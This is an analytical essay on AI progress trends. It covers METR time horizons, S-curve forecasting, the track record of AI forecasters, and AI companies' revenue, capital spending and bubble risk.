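Lewis raises a deeper objection, which would apply even if the tasks were perfect. Saying that something grows exponentially requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, but nobody knows whether 10 points on a benchmark represent the same gain in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Benchmarks can therefore rank models without showing how much better one is than another.

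Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon leads to strange conclusions. Lewis uses 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. By that measure, the 426-minute increase would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Even on the 80% horizon, the step would be 40% as large as all earlier progress.

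Lewis suspects that the trend is exponential because the time people need grows multiplicatively as problems get harder. A child who hasn't memorised the times tables takes several times as long over them as an adult, and that adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that takes a doctoral student an afternoon. Research on how long people take over test questions shows the same pattern. A model that improves by equal steps would then master tasks that take people exponentially longer. In METR's results, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks solved.

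METR's chart and the capability index look so different because they plot capability on different scales. Their equations are almost the same, but the index plots C directly, while METR plots a time horizon whose logarithm corresponds to C. Plotted as a logarithm, the horizon looks much like the index. We can't tell from either chart which scale measures "true" capability. An early version of the index also made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had the opposite impression.

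Lewis extends the argument to the speed-up of 2024. METR's task set combines short, single-step actions with longer tasks made of many steps, where small improvements in per-step reliability have a larger effect. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. The horizon started to rise faster around when models had mastered the short actions and moved on to the long tasks. The capability index changed in a similar way around the same time, when harder reasoning benchmarks with steeper slopes arrived. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that doesn't combine different types of task in this way, shows no speed-up.

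As Lewis acknowledges, this evidence is far from conclusive. Epoch AI's explanation, that developers didn't train for WeirdML V2, fits the same facts. A join in the tests also can't explain later signs of acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, and OpenAI's pretraining loss, which isn't a benchmark result, began to fall much faster in early 2026. The 2024 acceleration is less certain than Epoch AI's test suggests, but the more recent acceleration has better support.

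These problems don't affect the claim that newer models are better than older ones, which only requires ranking them. Nor do they affect the claim that the length of well-specified software tasks a model can do half the time has been doubling every few months, since minutes are real units and people pay for work by the hour. But "AI capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone says what they are counting. People who expect AI to fade have the same problem, because scores that flatten near 100% on an old benchmark don't show that capability has levelled off. Lewis thinks economic indicators are the least bad summary, since money at least measures something people care about.

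### Famous proofs and ordinary research

The strongest results of 2026 can't be plotted on either chart. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic's models also proved the Riemann hypothesis that month. METR can't time people on these problems because people had tried for decades, or 167 years for the Riemann hypothesis, without solving them.

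These results refute any claim that AI can only repeat what people already know. They also come from the field where answers are easiest to check. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. A proof doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, so these successes don't give a success rate. Measuring that rate requires a fixed list of tasks, chosen in advance.

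Epoch AI used such a list in November 2026, when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the capability index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, stopped after their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

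METR reported a similar weakness in its November update. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that such results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

Both tests are small, and Epoch AI's set a high standard. A model that gets 82% of the way to a professional standard may save a researcher considerable time even if it never meets the standard on its own. But the models in Epoch AI's test preferred their own output to better work by people, so a developer that used them to grade open-ended research would reward the habits it wanted to remove.

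## Whether a trend can be extended into the future

Most forecasts of continued growth take a line that has risen for years and extend it. The argument has three premises:

1. The trend has held for years.
2. People know what causes it.
3. Those causes will last for as long as the forecast runs.

METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, although it has doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. 80,000 Hours attributes this growth to four causes: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents. All four depend on growing compute and research staff. Extending the trend also requires these causes to continue, which is much harder to support because a past trend gives only indirect evidence about how long its causes will last.

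### From three hours to a month of work

According to 80,000 Hours, the best models of September 2026 could do tasks of about three hours with 80% success. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double this many times:

log2(167 / 3) = 5.8

At four months per doubling, the trend reaches that point in 23 months, in August 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it takes 41 months, until early 2030. Reaching a year of work, about 2,000 hours, takes another 3.6 doublings, or 14 more months at the faster pace.

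The projected date also depends on the starting point. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, also reports, in scoring a forecast for the end of the year, that models had reached three-hour tasks by April. If they stayed on trend after that, they reached about seven hours by September, and the projected date for month-long tasks shifts earlier, to early 2028.

Starting from real work instead of METR's tasks gives a much later date. OpenAI's published success rates imply an 80% horizon of roughly 16 minutes for its own researchers' requests in October. Reaching a month of work would take another 9.3 doublings, or until late 2029 at four months per doubling. But the same data imply a horizon of about 13 minutes in March. At that rate of growth, a doubling takes almost two years and a month of work is 18 years away. Two rough estimates are too little to support an 18-year forecast,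 but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The 2028 date therefore assumes that the pace on tidy tasks also applies to ordinary ones.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

The usual objection is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, in which growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling L is already used up:

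growth rate of y = k × (1 − y/L)

While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows exponentially at the rate k. The full solution is:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

The turning point t0 is the moment when y reaches half of L and stops accelerating. The exponential that matches the early part of this curve is L × e^(k(t − t0)). Dividing the logistic curve by that exponential gives a simple result:

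logistic / exponential = 1 − y/L

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential. The table shows this for a quantity that starts out doubling every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Time left until the turning point |
|---|---|---|
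| 1% | 1% | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 17 months |
| 10% | 10% | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | None |

A year before the turning point, the curve is only about a tenth below the exponential. METR's estimates for the best models are far too imprecise to show a gap that small. Even at the turning point, the curve is only one doubling behind the exponential.

A smooth exponential trend can't support either the claim that no ceiling is near or a forecast of where growth will level off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling. Their most extreme example is a curve that stays perfectly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows, so even unlimited, error-free measurements before that point would reveal nothing about the ceiling.

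Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to put the turning point too close to the present and the ceiling too low, at about twice the current level. Peak oil forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent decline in world production, but production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 used an S-curve to predict a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the real number was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the turning point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow abruptly.

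*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of curve to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. All four fitted about equally well, but they give very different dates for when AI could complete a month-long task.

| Shape of the curve | 50% success | 80% success, task of typical difficulty for its length | 80% success, random task of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
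| Power law, somewhat faster than exponential | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Quadratic, steadily accelerating | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

The last two columns differ because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Models have since improved faster than any of these central dates suggest. If the horizon at 50% success was about a working week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, it will reach a month around July 2027.

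### A plateau that didn't come

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most direct case for an S-curve. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons up to November 2025 and finds that the turning point passed in June 2025.

A logistic curve is above half its ceiling once it passes its turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing near it must have a ceiling below about 4.6 hours. METR's revised task set raised GPT-5's figure by 55%, which would lift that ceiling to about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, scored about 12 hours, and by September the best models were beyond 16. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a "hall of fame" of people who predicted a plateau too early, ahead of official forecasts that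 solar power was about to level off.

Ge and colleagues used a fitting method that made an early ceiling likely. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so an error of half an hour counted equally for GPT-2, which could barely do tasks of a few seconds, and for GPT-5. The last few models therefore largely determined the curve's shape. However, they presented the curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and said that nobody could rule out either shape from the data alone.

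Their second model is more useful. It treats capability as a product of separate technologies, here the pretrained model and its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that such a product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly each time one of the technologies passes its turning point, and finally stops. With three technologies that each double capability every year, total growth would be eightfold a year, then fourfold, then twofold, then nothing. Ge and colleagues put the turning point for pretrained models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The first date doesn't fit what happened next. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run.

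The theorem also contains the standard reply to the S-curve objection, which is that exponential growth can last as long as new S-curves keep starting. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by 64 before it runs out, which is six doublings, or two years at four months each. If the next method is ready on time, growth continues at the same rate. If it arrives a year late, the six doublings take three years, and the average doubling time rises from four months to six. The trend would end if the next method never arrived.

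80,000 Hours argues that new methods come from deliberate search rather than luck. When researchers notice that a method is yielding smaller gains, they start looking for another, and they have found one every year or two. More fundamental advances, such as the transformer, have come about once a decade. This argument is reasonable as long as the number of researchers and the compute for their experiments keep growing, so it is another version of the third premise.

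### Trends that lasted and trends that broke

Moore's law is the favourite precedent for extending an exponential trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, had 208 billion across two joined pieces of silicon. That is 26 doublings in 53 years, almost exactly one every two years.

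The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea of stacked S-curves into a "law of accelerating returns". He traced the price of computing through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each took over as the one before reached its limits. Computing is the best example of stacked S-curves, but Kurzweil chose it knowing that the sequence had continued. Someone who looked only at technologies with five successful generations would conclude that a successor always appears.

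The airspeed record shows that a long trend of technological progress can stop. Astral Codex Ten describes the record as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved, reached its limit and was replaced by a better one. Until the 1970s, the record appeared to show accelerating returns. It then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company wanted to pay for the next generation. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, and airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor.

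The growth trend in nuclear power ended even sooner, though it hadn't reached a physical limit. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had only 104. Reactors became more expensive to build, electricity demand grew more slowly than planners had expected, and many people didn't want a reactor nearby.

The clearest difference between trends that lasted and trends that stalled is whether each step paid for the next. Smaller transistors were cheaper and better, so chipmakers sold more chips and could afford the next factory. A faster airliner burned more fuel to save a few hours, and a nuclear reactor tied up billions for a decade before it earned anything. Physical limits mattered too. Engineers could keep shrinking transistors for half a century, but clock speeds, which had risen as transistors shrank, stalled around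 2005 because faster chips got too hot. Manufacturers kept improving chips by putting more processors on each one.

AI resembles chips in that the price of a given ability falls about 13-fold a year, and customers have so far bought much more as the price fell. But each advance at the frontier costs more than the last, as it did for aircraft, and data centres face local opposition, much as reactors did. Nobody knows of a physical limit on machine intelligence near the present level. The comparison suggests watching whether AI's revenue keeps up with its costs and whether the public will tolerate it, because too little revenue or too much opposition could end the trend even if the technology still worked.

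Nguyen and Fithian point out that Moore's law tracks a physical quantity, the transistor count, while METR's chart plots a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks can raise that estimate even if the AI systems being tested stay the same.

### What to assume if nobody understands the causes

Astral Codex Ten offers a fallback for people who distrust every model of AI progress. Under Lindy's law, a trend that nobody understands should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. One way to make this precise is:

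chance of lasting another s years = t / (t + s)

Here t is the trend's age. If AI's scaling era began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, so it had a 7/9 (about 78%) chance of lasting another two years.

The answer depends on when the trend began. The four-month doubling time dates only from 2024. If that trend is two and a half years old, it has a 44% chance of ending within two years, and the forecast of a month-long task in August 2028 depends on it lasting almost that long. Sandberg and colleagues also urge caution with this kind of reasoning. It is most useful as a warning against assuming that a trend will end just because someone is looking at it now. What people know about the causes of AI's growth, including how long chip factories take to build, should count for more than the trend's age.

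### How forecasters have done

Forecasts made by extending recent trends have done well lately. In Todd's October 2026 scoring, superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little progress, and company leaders slightly too much. The leaders' predictions for six months ahead would have been about right for six to 18 months ahead. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was around 2054, but AI first solved one in September 2026.

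Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that forecasters were much more accurate about 2025 alone. The first four rows give the median forecast in that survey, with the SWE-bench figures taken from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The rest come from Todd.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
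| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |

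Forecasts in the 2025 survey were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and almost exactly right on another. So "almost everyone underestimated it" is a fair summary of Todd's comparisons but not of every forecast. It also applies to capability and revenue, not to the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Todd's explanation of his own errors supports extrapolation over short periods. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. He had also read benchmark scores too literally. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

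*AI 2027* is a useful test of whether forecasts can overestimate progress, because it predicted some of the fastest progress of any detailed forecast published by then. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation, scores on SWE-bench and AI's help with research were behind the predictions. By July, new data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

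AI 2027, published in April 2025, had AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best people) during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can average 75% of the scenario's pace while one component runs ahead of schedule, and the speedup of research matters more than OpenAI's valuation.

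In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours, and she added a little in case the faster trend was real. Within weeks her forecast looked too low, because Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November was about 40 hours, between her two forecasts. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but her correction may have overshot by about as much as her first forecast fell short.

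Cotra also doubts that the horizon will remain meaningful at that length. A one-hour bug hunt is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of jobs that take a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, some could manage while others did the individual jobs, and they might handle projects of almost any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without any new ability. She expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

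### How far a good record reaches

Small errors in the estimated pace compound over time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. Projections from the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 1.9 after one year, 3.4 after two years, and 22 after five. These figures assume that growth stays exponential, and the possibility that it might not adds much more uncertainty.

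The successful forecasts also covered a period in which the causes of progress hadn't yet reached their limits. Eighteen months of beating expectations shows that forecasters were wrong to bet against a trend whose inputs were still growing, but not what happens when those inputs stop growing. For 2027 and perhaps 2028, the recent trend is a better guide than a hunch that it must be about to slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted in early 2026 that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. 80,000 Hours says that reinforcement learning now makes up most of the compute used for training, but the reported doubling time was still under four months in November. Forecasts beyond 2028 have to predict whether the inputs will keep growing.

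### Are 2028 to 2032 the decisive years?

Compute for AI has been growing about threefold a year, but Todd expects growth of only about 50% a year once AI can't take a larger share of chip production. Research staff can't keep multiplying either. If only compute growth slows, he thinks progress that now takes two years would take three to five. If hiring slows too, he thinks it would take five to seven.

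For the trend to continue, AI has to earn enough to pay for each larger round of training, and it has to start doing researchers' work before companies run out of researchers to hire. Todd expects that between 2028 and 2032, either AI will help to remove these limits or progress will slow. He gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to it arriving more slowly but before 2036, and 30% to all other outcomes, including AI remaining a tool for decades. He adds that his estimates can change by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

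Todd also concludes that if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by about 2030, its chance of arriving in any given year falls substantially. This assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings about as many advances as the last. A slowdown from twelvefold growth a year to 2.2-fold would then cut the yearly number of advances to about a third (ln 2.2 / ln 12 = 0.32). If discoveries depend instead on the total amount of research under way, they would be most likely after 2030, when there are more chips and researchers than ever. Scaling laws and the falling productivity of research support Todd's assumption, but a single unexpected idea, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, wouldn't have to follow it.

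Any trend will either slow or not slow, so the argument is informative only if the two outcomes are very different, which they need not be. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of whether AI will soon automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then accelerate, which the argument treats as one. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate. AI labour has so far sped up research without running into a shortage of compute for experiments, but that shortage could still come later.

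Automation could then roughly cancel out the slowdown in chips. In the earlier model of fully automated research, effective compute grows about ninefold a year if compute grows 56% a year and each doubling of research effort yields 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. That is slightly slower than today's twelvefold growth. If each doubling of effort yields 0.4 doublings of efficiency instead, effective compute would only double each year.

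Both outcomes could happen at once in different fields. AI might keep improving quickly at mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but more slowly at research strategy and management, where real results take years. Progress could also slow for reasons unrelated to the race. A war over Taiwan, a financial crisis or a government decision could cut investment in 2027, before AI reaches any of the limits Todd describes.

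A slowdown could also be temporary. If compute grew 56% a year, it would still increase tenfold in a little over five years, and companies could use that time to build factories and find customers. Todd thinks most of the obstacles could be overcome eventually, though some might delay artificial general intelligence (AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people) until the late 2030s.

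The limits also won't all take effect at the same time. Training runs should reach their maximum useful length around 2027, while the leading developers may still be increasing their share of the world's chips in 2030. Each limit would remove part of the growth, and a gradual slowdown is hard to detect in measurements as noisy as METR's. Progress could be well below the old trend for a year or more before anyone could show that it had slowed.

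## Users, revenue and investment

AI's progress depends on spending that grows every year. Most of the money has come from a feedback loop in which better models attract more use, which brings in revenue, which pays for the computing power to build still better models. Rising sales also attract money from lenders and shareholders. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) therefore tracks the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of where AI is heading.

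The loop can break in several places:

- Customers may not want the new model. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its plan.
- Competition may cut prices faster than use grows, so revenue falls while people use AI more.
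- The bill for compute may exceed revenue by more than investors will cover.
- More compute may improve the models too little for customers to pay extra, since halving a model's reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

The two leading developers differ widely in how much revenue they bring in for each dollar they spend on compute. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, which gives about $1.70 of revenue per dollar. OpenAI should take in about $35 billion in 2026 if its sales stay flat through December. It has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute, which gives about 70 cents of revenue per dollar.

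A company whose revenue triples every year can reasonably spend more on compute than it earns, because next year's sales will cover this year's bill. If its revenue stops growing, someone else has to fund the difference. The loop between revenue and investment therefore depends on how fast revenue grows as well as how large it is.

### Trying AI and relying on it

People took up AI faster than earlier digital technologies. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer took three years to get that far. AI had the advantage that anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free, while a household in 1984 had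 to buy a computer.

In the same research, only 9% of workers used generative AI every working day. In the summer of 2025, about 9% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. OpenAI's records show that in July 2025 about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. More than 70% of those messages were unrelated to work. By October 2025 OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of humanity.

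Spending is a better guide to reliance, because businesses seldom keep paying for something they don't use. In June PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, reported that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year. It estimated that customers from a year earlier were now spending 40% to 70% more in total, even after accounting for those who had left.

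Anthropic's growth probably came much more from new customers than from existing customers spending more. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. If the customers of a year ago increased their spending by 40% to 70%, as PitchBook estimated, they would account for only $2 billion to $2.4 billion of the new total, and newer customers for 86% or more. PitchBook made its estimate before Anthropic published its accounts, so the true split may be less extreme. But growth that depends on finding new customers has to slow as fewer potential customers remain.

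Heavier use by existing customers could matter more to revenue than the number of users. In August 2025 OpenAI earned less than $20 a year per weekly user. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. If 100 million office workers used a hundredth as much, their employers would pay $600 billion a year, about six times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together.

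### From $2 billion to more than $100 billion

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. These figures for OpenAI and Anthropic combined come from You and Bye.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
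| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. However, growth slowed during 2026. 80,000 Hours puts the yearly growth factor at 5.5 for the period to the end of September. Quarterly results also show the slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $10.4 billion in the first quarter, $18.3 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third, an increase of 75% and then 47%. Anthropic's figures are from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and OpenAI's are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year (1.47^4).

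The combined figures mix two accounting methods. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate is partly a forecast, because it combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use.

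OpenAI's next quarterly results could show healthy growth even though its sales were flat throughout the autumn quarter. A run rate of $50 billion means about $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than it earned in the third quarter, when sales were still rising.

You and Bye suggest that revenue may grow in spurts. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Its growth then slowed to tripling each year. Coding agents may have caused a similar spurt in 2026, after they became reliable enough around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, the next spurt would need another breakthrough in usefulness, such as agents that can run large projects or do most office work. OpenAI's trouble could also be mainly due to customers moving to Anthropic or to Google's new Neon model, which is gaining market share, rather than spending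 less on AI. Outsiders can't yet tell whether this is the case, because Anthropic hasn't reported its fourth quarter.

### What $10 trillion would require

80,000 Hours extends the revenue trend to $10 trillion a year, a level at which it thinks AI could probably do most remote work. Starting from $100 billion in autumn 2026, revenue has to grow a hundredfold:

years needed = ln 100 / ln (yearly growth factor)

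| Yearly growth | Years to $10 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 times | 2.7 | Mid-2029 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | End of 2030 |
| 2 times | 6.6 | Mid-2033 |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | Early 2038 |

Constant growth is a generous assumption, since companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger. Suppose that revenue triples in the first year, doubles in the second, grows 50% in the third and then grows 25% a year, like a mature technology company. It would reach $900 billion after three years, but $10 trillion only after about fourteen. Revenue also triples in the first year of the path that reaches $10 trillion by 2030, so one year of tripled revenue wouldn't show which path AI is on.

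Ten trillion dollars is just under 10% of the world's current output, and about four times what the world would pay for a year's crude oil at $70 a barrel. According to 80,000 Hours, white-collar wages are about 25% of output, or roughly $25 trillion. If all AI revenue came from doing white-collar work, it would be:

revenue = $25 trillion × share of the work AI does × its price as a fraction of the wage

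To reach $10 trillion, the share and the price have to multiply to 0.4.

| Price of AI compared with the wage | Share of white-collar work AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| The same | 40% |
| Half | 80% |
| 40% | All of it |
| 20% | Twice all of it |

AI companies would therefore have to take over a large part of office work and keep their prices high. Keeping prices high may be harder, because the price of a given AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI companies might earn $10 trillion or less even if AI replaced $25 trillion of human labour.

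This weakens revenue as a measure of AI's importance. If AI did half of all white-collar work at 5% of the wage, AI revenue would be about $600 billion a year, far below the trend, even though office work would have changed greatly. Revenue could also exceed these limits if customers buy work that nobody pays people to do today, such as having agents check every line of a company's code each night.

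### Spending ahead of cash

Five American companies build much of the infrastructure for AI: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The blog post *AI Capex Arms Race* forecast that the four largest spenders would invest $610 billion to $665 billion in 2026, about 70% more than in 2025, which implies a little under $400 billion in 2025. According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July.

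Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generated was growing 23%. Amazon's businesses generated $148.5 billion in cash in the year to March 2026, up 30%. After capital spending, Amazon had $1.2 billion of this left as free cash flow, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

Epoch AI expected the five companies' combined free cash flow to reach zero around the third quarter of 2026, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it turned negative in the second quarter. The same trends implied that Alphabet's free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year, but both had turned negative by October 2026.

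All five companies are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years pays the cash immediately but subtracts only $10 billion a year from its profits, so it can be profitable while running short of cash. To cover the shortfall, companies have started to raise money from investors. The Decoder reports that Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares and that Amazon issued bonds.

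The five companies have also committed to spending much more in future, a total of more than $3 trillion according to Bloomberg figures reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Of this, $1.3 trillion is for future lease payments and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases, according to a Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg report (IT之家, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*, 2026). Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's is over $800 billion, nearly half of it for data centre leases that haven't started, some lasting 30 years. The total includes some unrelated items, such as consumer hardware and content licences.

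AI developers' commitments are larger relative to their income. Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). OpenAI has about $750 billion of compute commitments to the end of the decade (박, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, 2026). The table shows what OpenAI would earn from 2027 to 2030 if its revenue grew smoothly from $50 billion a year.

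| Yearly growth in revenue | OpenAI's total revenue, 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | $200 billion |
| 50% | $500 billion |
| 75% | $750 billion |
| 100% | $1,080 billion |
| 200% | $3,640 billion |

OpenAI's revenue has to grow about 75% a year to match its commitments, not counting staff costs. That is much slower than its revenue grew over the past year, but much faster than it has grown since September. OpenAI also has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026.

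### The case that this is a bubble

In an investment bubble, investors pay more for assets than they will ever earn back. The simplest argument that AI is in a bubble compares revenue with spending. David Cahn, of the investment firm Sequoia, calculated that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure. He doubled the cost of the infrastructure to leave room for other costs and profit. By the same method, $730 billion of capital spending would require about $1.5 trillion of revenue a year. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion, about a seventh of that amount.

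The gap between revenue and spending closes in about three and a half years if revenue triples every year while spending grows 70%, but it never closes if both grow 70%. The estimate leaves out what Google and Meta earn by using AI to improve search and advertising, so the true gap is smaller, but investors are still relying on several more years of very fast growth.

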